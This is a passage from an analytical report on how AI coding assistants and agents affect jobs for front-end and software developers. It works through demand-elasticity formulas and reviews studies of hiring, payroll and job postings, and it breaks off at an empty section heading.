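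Freelancer.com's chief executive, Matt Barrie, said the jobs often come from small companies and entrepreneurs who use AI for a first attempt and then run into problems they can't solve. These clients tend to think little work remains, and freelancers complain that they budget accordingly. One client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to repair 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book and expected each to take 15 minutes. Van Linda, whose rate is $65 an hour, turned it down. Another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck. If the book's pictures had needed that long, the job would have paid between $11 and $19 an hour.

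Web repairs could have the same problem, because a developer has to understand somebody else's code before fixing it, while the client sees a site that almost works. Using an agent might make the repair profitable at a low price, but it would also lower the price that clients expect. Agents with good instructions already do best on faults with a known rule, like missing labels, so paid repairs may shift towards problems that take a person to notice, such as the menu that trapped Axess Lab's screen-reader user. Freelancers disagree about how long the wider repair trade will last. Kym Dunbar, a writer and editor, expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to dry up within five to ten years. Van Linda has stopped taking repair jobs, and says that clients unhappy with AI pictures now come to him for hand-drawn ones.

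## How faster coding changes the number of jobs

Faster coding can reduce or increase the number of developers, depending mainly on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Two short formulas calculate the effect, but both rely on assumptions that look doubtful for front-end work.

### Two formulas

The first formula converts a faster task into a faster worker. If AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor k, the time needed for the whole job falls from 1 to

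1 − s + s/k

Suppose a front-end developer spends 40% of the week writing code (s = 0.4) and an agent makes that part five times as fast (k = 5). The same work now takes 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the week, so the developer can finish 47% more (1/0.68 = 1.47). Even an infinitely fast agent would raise output by only 67% (1/0.6 = 1.67).

The second formula converts output per worker into jobs. A is output per worker relative to before, here 1.47. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Employment changes by the factor

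A^(e − 1)

The reasoning comes from the economist James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), which assumes a competitive market in which the price follows the cost of labour. When each worker makes A times as much, the price falls to 1/A of its old level and customers buy A^e times as much. The number of workers needed is therefore A^e/A times the old number.

Suppose 100 developers build 1,000 restaurant booking sites a year at $5,000 each. With the coding agent, the price falls to $3,400 and each developer builds 14.7 sites a year instead of 10. If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, restaurants order about 1,210 sites, which takes 82 developers, so employment falls about 18%. If e is 1.5, they order about 1,780 sites, which takes 121 developers, so employment rises about 21%. If e is 1, employment doesn't change.

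An A of 1.47 is close to the lower estimate for pull requests at the 802-developer company. Demirer and colleagues measured a 30% rise in releases, which would put A at about 1.3. Employment would then fall 12% or rise 14%.

### When the assumptions fail

Nobody knows s precisely. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper whose summary of earlier studies put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. With k = 5, output gains would range from 8% to 95%. The formula also assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but developers may spend more time checking what the agent wrote.

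The price may not fall as far as the developer's time does. A web agency might keep half the saving as profit. Or the developer's work may be only half of what the restaurant pays for, with the rest going on photographs, design and text. Either way the price falls 16% instead of 32%, which changes the results a lot:

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs if the price falls 32% | Jobs if the price falls 16% |
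|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −26% |
| 1 | no change | −19% |
| 1.5 | +21% | −12% |
| 2 | +47% | −4% |
| 2.5 | +78% | +5% |

With the smaller price cut, demand needs an elasticity of about 2.2, not 1, to keep employment level.

The formula also assumes that people stay in the process. Bessen's model covers technology that makes each worker more productive, and he notes that demand no longer matters for employment once a machine does the whole job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill whole posts. Unemployment in the simulation rose 7.2 points even at an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more jobs, and the losses nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and above. The exact thresholds mean little because the market is artificial, but AI does fill the whole post when a restaurant owner gets a finished site from an app builder.

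The formula leaves out timing. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates products that already exist when AI arrives from products that companies create later. In its main model, by year 15 the existing products have lost 2.16% of all initial hired hours and the later ones have added 2.42%. The net gain is only 0.26%, and it goes to people working on new products. A developer who maintains an old site could lose hours well before companies advertise the new work.

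### Who ends up with the work

Both formulas treat front-end development as a fixed list of tasks that belongs to front-end developers, but companies can change who does what. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, distinguish three ways in which coding assistants affect a company's demand for labour: the company makes more software (scale), needs less labour for the same software (in effect, substitution), and moves tasks between roles and levels of seniority. The formulas cover only the first two.

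The third can easily outweigh them. In the favourable case above, with e = 1.5, the work for front-end developers grows by 21%. If designers, product managers and back-end developers take over 18% of that larger amount, the gain disappears. They would only need enough front-end skill to direct an agent and judge the page. *Bundling & Unbundling Capabilities (and AI)*, by the newsletter writer cutlefish, collects headlines in which product managers become "AI builders" and designers become "designer engineers", though headlines are weak evidence of what companies do. Work can also move to front-end developers, since an agent lets them write the server code for the booking form.

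How easily a task can be separated from a job depends on what ties it to the job's other tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that exposure to AI alone is a poor guide to displacement, because employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and some bundles are costly to break. According to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, three things hold a bundle together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can only measure jointly. Turning a finished design into a web page has few such ties, because anyone can compare the page with the design. Deciding what a restaurant's booking form does when two customers want the last table has more, because the answer involves the design, the back-end server and the restaurant's rules.

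An employer's incentive to automate a job also depends on how many tasks the job contains. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that an employer saves a whole salary by automating the last task in a job, but much less by automating one task out of twenty. Employers therefore have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks. In a job with more tasks, the worker can spend the saved time doing the remaining ones better, which may raise pay. By this argument, a developer who only converts designs into pages is at more risk than one who also talks to the client, tests with a screen reader and maintains the site, even if both have the same exposure score.

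It also matters which tasks AI takes over. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work from both, yet the accounting clerks' wages rose and the inventory clerks' fell, because the remaining tasks were so different. Front-end developers would resemble the accounting clerks if agents took over the fiddly styling and left them the work that needs judgement, but the inventory clerks if agents took over the skilled coding and left them to click through pages looking for faults.

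Junior jobs can decline even when total employment grows. Suppose juniors and seniors each do half the hours on a project at the same pay, and coding takes up 70% of a junior's time but 20% of a senior's. An agent that codes five times as fast cuts the junior hours per project by 56% and the senior hours by 16%. With e = 1.5, total employment rises 25%, but senior jobs rise 64% and junior jobs fall 14%. Seniors are actually paid more, so the price would fall less, senior jobs would grow less and junior jobs would fall more. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* has a related theoretical result: a company can keep its top job intact and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Raymond and Dillon's data fit this pattern, with the fall in hiring concentrated among juniors in code-heavy roles.

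Companies seem to rewrite jobs as well as cut them. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings and judge which ones AI could speed up. The average exposure of posted jobs to AI declined through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39.5% came from employers changing the tasks within similar jobs. The study covers the whole economy and measures only what employers wrote in advertisements. Still, if that much adjustment happens inside jobs, counting people with the title "front-end developer" will miss much of it.

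### How much more software people want

Nobody seems to have estimated the elasticity of demand for websites or interfaces, so the argument relies on evidence from software in general and from older industries.

The optimists' best evidence is the growth in developer jobs so far. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that US software output has grown about 9.3% a year after adjusting for prices. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Because output grew faster than productivity, demand for developers rose, and the US has added over 400,000 since ChatGPT came out. Dividing the two long-run growth rates suggests an elasticity of a little over 2. That estimate is too high because it attributes all the growth in software to falling prices, when people were also getting richer and buying smartphones.

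Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case that faster coding will create more engineering jobs. They argue that farm machinery cut farm jobs because people can only eat so much, but they see no such limit on demand for software anywhere near. A modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code, and people now make small one-off tools that nobody would have paid for before. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI is a poor substitute for engineers, because somebody must still decide what to build and answer for the result, so they expect more software to mean more engineers. Laurie Voss, whom Willison quotes, adds that every new piece of software requires finding out what people want, and that this work will eventually make up the whole job.

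In *The End of Front-End Development*, front-end developer Comeau (2023) says every company he worked for had far more to build than its developers could manage. He imagines a large company that pays an agency $500,000 because four developers of its own would cost $600,000. If AI lets two developers do the work, the company can hire them for $300,000. In-house jobs can grow this way, but total jobs would fall unless the company also ordered more work, because two people would do what took about four and the agency would lose a client.

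Sceptics reply that cheaper production creates jobs only where people wanted more than they could afford. Fortune (2026) asks whether AI will unlock such demand or just do the existing work with fewer people. Bessen's own historical figures support the sceptics' caution. The elasticity of US demand for cotton cloth fell from about 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Employment in each industry grew for decades as productivity rose sharply, but then declined.

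His explanation is that people buy a product for every use worth more to them than its price. A price cut therefore brings in many new uses when the product is expensive but few when it is already cheap. In one version of his model, the elasticity equals the price divided by the average value of all the possible uses, so a product that costs twice the average value has an elasticity of 2, and one that costs half has 0.5. By this logic, the cheaper websites get, the less another price cut does for employment. A restaurant needs only one booking page, and its customers eat out only so often. The finding by Demirer and colleagues that a moderate rise in new apps brought no rise in total use also fits this view, though it is early evidence.

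The blogger davidsj raises a different objection in *Jevons Inversion*. He accepts that demand for software will grow enormously, as coal use did when steam engines became more efficient (the "Jevons paradox"), but expects most of the new software to be made by people who don't think of themselves as engineers. In that case the formula fails however high e is, because more demand for software need not mean more demand for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They note that the languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon program, but that the main barrier was making good decisions and being accountable for them, not syntax.

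That reply works better for a bank than for a restaurant, whose owner already makes the decisions and often accepts the risk of a faulty page. On this evidence, demand for software as a whole probably still has an elasticity above 1. For simple websites built by paid developers, the elasticity is probably below 1, because most businesses that want a simple website can already get one cheaply.

### Bank tellers and website builders

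Optimists' favourite historical example is the bank teller. According to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, and the tellers who remained did more selling and advising. CCIA, a technology trade association, puts teller employment at around 500,000 in the 1980s and nearly 600,000 by 2010.

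Bessen's two urban figures don't by themselves produce growth in teller jobs, though. Having 65% as many tellers per branch, in 1.43 times as many branches, gives 93% of the original number, so the growth must have had other sources too. The growth also did not last. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, found that US banks had 19% fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035, partly because customers who bank on their phones have less reason to visit a branch.

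Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' tasks, while phones removed the reason to visit a branch. Chatbots could do something similar to interfaces if diners use them to book tables and never see the restaurant's page. The comparison is limited because coding agents went from barely usable to routine in about a year. Cash machines did much the same few things for decades, which gave banks time to open branches and tellers time to learn new work.

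Website builders are a closer match. Comeau recalls that Homestead let people make web pages without code within two years of the first CSS in 1996, and that WordPress, Webflow and others followed, each accompanied by predictions that web developers would become obsolete. A bakery or dentist now pays about $20 a month for a Squarespace template instead of tens of thousands of dollars for a developer. Developers stayed employed because they moved to larger, more complicated applications.

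Comeau gives no employment figures, so his example shows that the occupation survived, but not that cheaper sites made it grow. Customers who wanted cheap sites built their own. Developers' move to more expensive work also depended on the limits of templates, which app builders relax. In 2023, Comeau expected the pattern to continue mainly because language models could not check their own work, but agents now often do.

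## Hiring of software developers at firms

Large companies hired far fewer software developers after 2022. Coding assistants probably caused between a tenth and a half of the fall, mostly because companies hired fewer junior developers. There is no sign that the assistants led companies to dismiss more people. Job postings for developers have partly recovered since early 2025, mainly for senior roles. None of the studies counts front-end developers separately, so these findings apply to developers in general.

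### The trouble with comparing companies

The simplest way to measure AI's effect on hiring is to compare companies that bought an AI tool with companies that didn't. Raymond and Dillon found that this comparison can suggest either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, even with the same data. They matched GitHub's sales records with figures from Revelio Labs, which compiles LinkedIn profiles and job postings, for 5,414 private companies from January 2021 to June 2025. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, technical hiring at the companies that bought GitHub Copilot fell 10.1% relative to the other companies, while their technical headcount rose 6.7%. Both changes largely reflect the hiring boom of 2021, when the Copilot buyers hired unusually heavily, which left them with more staff and meant their hiring had further to fall.

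Studies disagree about how AI affects early-career employment. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by Baird and colleagues that links Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers, and research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that links AI adoption to slower hiring of juniors. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no fall in early-career employment that AI adoption could explain. Companies that choose AI early may have been growing or reorganising anyway, which could explain why the results differ.

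### GitHub's contract reviews

Raymond and Dillon got around this by using the timing of companies' contract reviews with GitHub. Developers at a large company usually can't install Copilot until legal, security and finance staff approve it. Every company in the study already paid GitHub to store its code, and met GitHub's sales staff on a fixed schedule, usually once a year, to review the contract. Buying Copilot was easier at a review because the company had already brought together the people who had to approve it. GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023, and its records from December 2022 show when each company's next review was due.

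The review dates pushed some companies toward Copilot earlier than others, for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans. Suppose one company's review fell in February 2023 and another's in October. Over the spring and summer, only the first had been pushed, but both faced the same interest rates and tax rules. If the first company's hiring then drops below the second's, Copilot is a likely cause.

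The push led more companies to buy Copilot. Before their reviews, about 4% of the companies still without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed companies were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review. Companies reviewed early were somewhat larger, which could have distorted the comparison, but the results hardly changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed for separate trends by size and industry.

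### Fewer hires, no more departures

A year after their review, companies hired 7.6% fewer technical workers (people who build, test, run or secure software) a month than companies still waiting for a review. That figure is an average over all reviewed companies, but the review led only about a fifth of them to buy Copilot. If Copilot caused the whole fall, hiring at that fifth must have dropped much more. On that assumption, Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring there fell 29%, which would take the average company from about 55 hires a quarter to about 39.

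The 29% is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% is more certain, but its interval only just excludes zero. Two further checks make Copilot a more believable cause. Contract reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring, so companies weren't just resetting their budgets at review time. Reviewed companies also hired as many accountants as before, so they weren't freezing office hiring in general.

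The study did not detect a rise in departures, and an increase of more than about 12% is unlikely. Postings for technical jobs fell by 14% and stayed open about as long as before, which suggests that companies wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them.

Total technical headcount barely moved because the cut in hiring was small relative to existing staff. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of the technical staff. Graduates looking for work would notice that cut long before it showed up in headcount.

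Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the study depends on GitHub's private sales records, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

### Junior and experienced engineers

The fall was very uneven. To see which jobs involved the most coding, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read people's LinkedIn descriptions of jobs they started between 2018 and 2022. Coding made up 47% of the described work for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality-assurance engineers. The share was lower for the other four technical roles, which included cybersecurity and systems engineering.

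Hiring didn't fall reliably more in code-heavy roles, and it didn't fall reliably more among juniors. It fell among juniors in code-heavy roles. Companies that bought Copilot because of the review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers a quarter. This changed where beginners start:

| Share of hires | Before Copilot | Estimated with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Junior technical hires who enter code-heavy roles | 72% | 52% |
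| Hires in code-heavy roles who are junior | 57% | 45% |
| Hires in other technical roles who are junior | 54% | 68% |

Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring of experienced software engineers fell by about 15%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change, and they describe hiring as stable. Companies became choosier. Newly hired experienced engineers were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Outside hiring for these jobs fell by about 13% after the review, while companies filled as many of them internally as before.

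Companies wanted fewer beginners even though beginners often gain the most speed from AI in experiments. A likely reason is that junior developers mostly do small coding tasks that someone else specifies and checks, and an experienced engineer with Copilot can do some of those tasks without handing them over. The experienced engineer's job also includes design decisions and responsibility for the result, which are harder to separate from the coding.

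The study's evidence on outsourcing is weaker. It found no sign that Copilot led the 4,509 companies in the sample with staff in India to move technical hiring there. If anything, hiring slowed slightly more in India than at home, but the estimates are very imprecise.

### Where front-end developers fit

None of the study's eight technical roles is front-end development. The "design engineer" role mostly covers people who design hardware and physical products. Revelio Labs groups back-end engineers and full-stack developers under "software engineering", and front-end developers are probably counted there or under application development. Both are code-heavy roles, so junior front-end hiring probably fell as well, but the study can't show whether it fell by more or less than 40%.

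There is some reason to expect a larger effect, because an experienced colleague with an AI tool can easily take over the junior task of turning a finished design into a page. But Copilot in this period was still mostly an assistant, and it couldn't open the page in a browser and correct the layout, which agents now do.

The main reason for caution about applying these results to today is that Claude Code and Cursor launched their versions for large companies in August and October 2025, after the data end. Agents might reduce junior hiring further or start to replace experienced engineers. Companies might also hire more juniors again if they had cut back expecting gains that never came, or if they ran short of experienced people. The sample also leaves out most of the small agencies that build websites for restaurants and shops. Its average company has about 8,300 employees and is 47 years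 old.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

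The declines again came from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs left their employers less often than before. The declines were larger in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks than in those where they mainly use it to augment their work.

The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, so it doesn't show how software developers in particular have fared. The pattern barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues remove every computer occupation, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain it alone. They report that employment of young developers fell, while base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones after ChatGPT's release. Companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay in that age group.

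It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference is about 9 points. One explanation is that something other than AI reduced young graduates' employment, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

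Earlier recessions raise a similar doubt. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites research by Meng and Chen that found similar relative declines for young workers in exposed occupations around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. For young workers, they gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The end of the boom can explain roughly 13 of those 30 points, but not the remaining 17.

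The payroll data may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed groups. Between 2022 and 2024 that gap was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in a large government survey. Most of the difference between the two sources came from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revised paper, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

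### Programmers of all ages

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that employment of programmers as a whole has grown more slowly since ChatGPT came out but has not declined. The paper, by two Federal Reserve economists, uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, and counts as "coders" people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of all workers. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year since. This fits Bessen's finding that the United States has added developers since ChatGPT came out.

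Crane and Soto checked whether coders did badly simply because the industries they work in did badly. They calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them. If a bank's other staff grew by 2%, for example, its coders would also grow by 2%. Since ChatGPT's release, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have in this calculation. From a base of about 5.7 million coders, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than expected after three years.

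Crane and Soto warn against saying that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have been coders found other work, perhaps in jobs that now use their coding skills. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though nearly all still pointed to slower growth.

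The timing is also ambiguous. The gap opens clearly on their charts only in the middle of 2024, which would fit a slow reaction to improving tools. But a statistical test for sudden changes dates the change to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They suspect the test detected the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

This study can't isolate front-end work either, because the survey groups web developers with computer scientists in a category that makes up a third of all the coders. A separate Federal Reserve note (2026) on AI adoption and companies' job postings found no significant effect on the labour market so far, which it described as unsurprising at such an early stage.

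### What job postings ask for

Changes in employers' demand for workers appear in job postings before they affect employment. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) used data on nearly all US online vacancies to compare software developer postings that asked for three years of experience or less with those that asked for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior postings fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. Junior postings in related computer occupations fell less, and there was no such shift in mechanical engineering.

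Part of the change came from employers raising the experience requirement within the same job titles. In the remaining junior postings, they put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but did not ask for more AI skills. The 15% fall therefore does not necessarily mean that employers advertised fewer jobs. If there are 100 junior and 100 senior postings, and employers raise the requirement on eight of the junior ones from three years to four, the count becomes 92 junior and 108 senior. That is a relative fall of 15%, even though employers are still advertising 200 jobs. The change still hurts graduates with no experience, because they can apply for fewer of those jobs.

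Wang and colleagues found that, across the whole economy, employers adjusted senior jobs mostly by changing which ones they advertised. For junior jobs, they also rewrote the tasks.

AI is a doubtful explanation for the early part of the shift, because Westby and colleagues saw it almost immediately after ChatGPT came out, when ChatGPT could do much less of a junior developer's job than today's tools. Employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do, or they may have favoured experienced developers because the slump in technology hiring had put more of them on the market. The fall was largest among big companies, which fits either explanation.

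### The recovery in postings

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%.

Software job postings remain 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while postings overall have roughly returned to theirs. Software postings must have been about 37% below the 2020 level when the recovery began, so they have regained roughly a quarter of what they lost.

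Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title, some of which were also senior, accounted for 37%. Some of the AI jobs probably involve building AI products, which is a different source of demand from ordinary companies using agents to write more software. Jobs below senior level accounted for the other 29% of the increase, but these may include mid-level developers as well as beginners.

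The recovery extends beyond the United States. Software's share of postings has risen in most of the large economies that Indeed tracks, though not in Germany or France. Anghel (2026) reports in *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says* that software postings in the United Kingdom rose by 14% from January 2025, while all postings fell by about 10%. Much of the British rise also came from senior and AI-related roles.

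Between May 2022 and May 2026, the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings, but they also recovered the most in the last year of that period. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the recovery's overlap with Claude Code's release a coincidence that "cannot be ignored", while accepting that it doesn't prove a cause. If AI were only replacing these workers, better AI should have made the fall steeper. But the jobs that fell furthest also had the most room to recover once the slump ended, so the pattern doesn't show that AI agents created the new demand.

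### What else happened in 2022

Technical hiring at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before those companies could buy Copilot. Something other than AI must therefore have started the decline, and there are several possible causes.

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates that same month. Higher rates hurt companies that spend investors' money for years before making a profit, as many software companies do. To test whether this explained the gap for young workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates. The gap barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, which weakens the test. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the main cause, since the gap kept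 widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Software companies had also hired too many people. During the pandemic, people spent more time and money online, and companies expanded to serve them. When shops and restaurants reopened, some of that business went away, and advertising revenue at Google and Meta fell in 2022. Employment at US software publishers had grown by almost 9% a year before the pandemic and more than 10% a year during it, but stopped growing after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto found that employment in the industries with the most coders is now about what the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Over-hiring therefore explains much of the slowdown in these industries. It explains less well why coders have become a smaller share of their workers, unless companies had hired too many coders in particular.

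A change in US tax law also took effect in 2022. Companies could previously deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. After the change, they had to spread the deduction over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only a fraction of the salaries in the first year and could owe tax on money it had already spent. This made developers more expensive to employ, but the evidence on how companies reacted is mixed. Crane and Soto cite one study that found lower research spending and a broader one that found no fall in companies' internal research. They also found slower growth in coder employment in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less.

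Each of these causes probably contributed, and Raymond and Dillon tried to work out how much was left for Copilot. Between 2022 and 2024, quarterly technical hiring at their companies fell by 29%, from an average of 55.3 people to 39.2. They made three calculations, each with a bolder assumption:

| Assumption | Share of the fall due to Copilot |
|---|---|
| Every company responded like the average reviewed company | 10% |
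| Only companies that bought Copilot because of the review cut hiring | 19% |
| Every company that bought Copilot cut hiring by the same proportion | 51% |

The last figure is only a rough maximum, because companies that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have cut hiring by more or by less. The calculations also leave out other ways AI might have reduced hiring, such as employees using ChatGPT or managers delaying recruitment because they expected better tools. Still, on this evidence at least half of the fall in hiring between 2022 and 2024 had other causes.

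### How hiring can fall because of AI while postings rise

The hiring cut and the recovery in postings can both be true because they measure different things. Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had an early push to buy Copilot with similar companies that did not, to estimate how much lower hiring was than it would otherwise have been. Indeed's figures track the change in total postings, whatever the cause.

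Some people can lose jobs to AI tools even while total software hiring grows. Suppose that lower interest rates, the end of the correction after the pandemic and new AI products would together have raised hiring by 25%. If AI tools then reduced hiring by 8% from that higher level, the total would still rise by 15% (1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15).

The two sets of figures also barely overlap in time. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, four months into the recovery, and cover assistants that suggest code. Most of the recovery happened while companies were adopting agents. Agents may have made software cheap enough for companies to start projects they would not have attempted before, in which case the scale effect has begun to outweigh the savings in labour. Repeating the contract-review study for agents would be the best test of this, but nobody has done so yet.

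The two sets of figures also reflect different kinds of job. Copilot reduced hiring of junior software engineers but had little effect on hiring of experienced ones, and the later recovery came mostly from senior roles. An employer that cut its graduate intake from ten to six and later added five senior engineers would appear in both sets. Payroll records support this reading, because the shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations widened from 15% to 19% while software postings recovered.

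The data may also cover different kinds of companies. The 5,414 companies in the contract-review study are mostly large and long established, while Indeed carries postings from employers of every size. Some juniors whom large companies turned away may have found work at smaller ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their payroll sample also contains few new small businesses, so it could miss such a shift.

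Finally, job postings may overstate the recovery in jobs. AI makes postings quicker to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that employers may now post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Postings and hires fell together in Raymond and Dillon's data, so postings were still a fair guide to hiring at that time, but the data cover the years before most of the recovery.

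## Jobs for front-end and web developers

Private data show that employers advertise fewer front-end jobs than they did in 2022 and that web developers make up a shrinking share of company staff. The US government still expects the number of web developers to grow slowly. Some of the decline may only reflect changing job titles, because employers increasingly want front-end developers who also write back-end code, and some now ask designers to deliver working interfaces.

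### Openings and staff by job title

LeadDev's *Does AI spell the death of front-end engineering?* (2025) reports figures from TalentNeuron, a job market analysis firm. Worldwide postings for front-end developers fell 25% between January 2024 and January 2025, while full-stack postings rose 9%. Front-end postings stalled in spring 2022 and had not returned to their peak.

Today's coding agents can't have caused that fall, because the period ended a month before Claude Code came out and the stall began before ChatGPT was released. Assistants such as Copilot may have contributed, but Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that other causes account for at least half of the wider fall in technical hiring. Front-end developers may not have done unusually badly. TalentNeuron also found that demand for developers in jobs without an AI focus had fallen 24% since 2023, so full-stack work looks like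 the exception.

Sarah Doughty, a recruitment adviser, told LeadDev that there were fewer front-end roles than ten years earlier because full-stack developers give companies more flexibility. Doughty had not seen AI change front-end hiring and blamed layoffs on rushed recruitment during the pandemic. Lars Faye, who co-founded a web agency, knew of no developer who had lost a client because of AI. But Faye had put off hiring an intern because of a limited budget and more productive tools, a kind of job loss that rarely shows up in the data.

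Pave, which sells pay data to employers, has figures that run into 2026. They cover more than 10,000 companies, and Pave treats web development as a single group of jobs.

| Share who are web developers | Late 2023 | Early 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 0.15% | 0.11% | −27% |
| New hires | 0.19% | 0.06% | −68% |

In late 2023, web developers made up a larger share of new hires than of existing staff at these companies. By early 2026, their share of new hires was about half their share of staff. If web developers leave their jobs about as often as everyone else, their share of staff will keep shrinking. The latest hiring figure is also below the downward trend of the previous two years, which could be an early effect of agents, though one quarter is weak evidence.

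The share would have dropped by as much if the number of web developers had stayed the same while total staff grew by 36% in those 27 months, so the drop doesn't prove that the number fell. That much growth is unlikely at a fixed set of companies, but the set may have changed as Pave gained customers.

Pave's group of web developers is also oddly small. Many companies probably classify the people who build their products' interfaces as software engineers, so the group may mostly be people who maintain their employers' own websites. Company staff records also leave out self-employed developers.

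Pave blames AI, website builders such as Webflow, and hiring in cheaper countries, but does not measure how much each contributed. Its pay figures suggest that beginners have suffered most. Companies pay newly hired junior web developers 79.5% of the market median, while senior hires get a "130% premium". Taken literally, that is 2.3 times the median, though Pave probably means 1.3 times. The low pay for juniors is at odds with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that base pay grew faster for young software developers than for older ones. Web developers may have done worse than other programmers, but the two sources are not directly comparable, because Pave measures the level of pay for new hires and the payroll study measures pay growth for all staff.

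### Lost work or a new title

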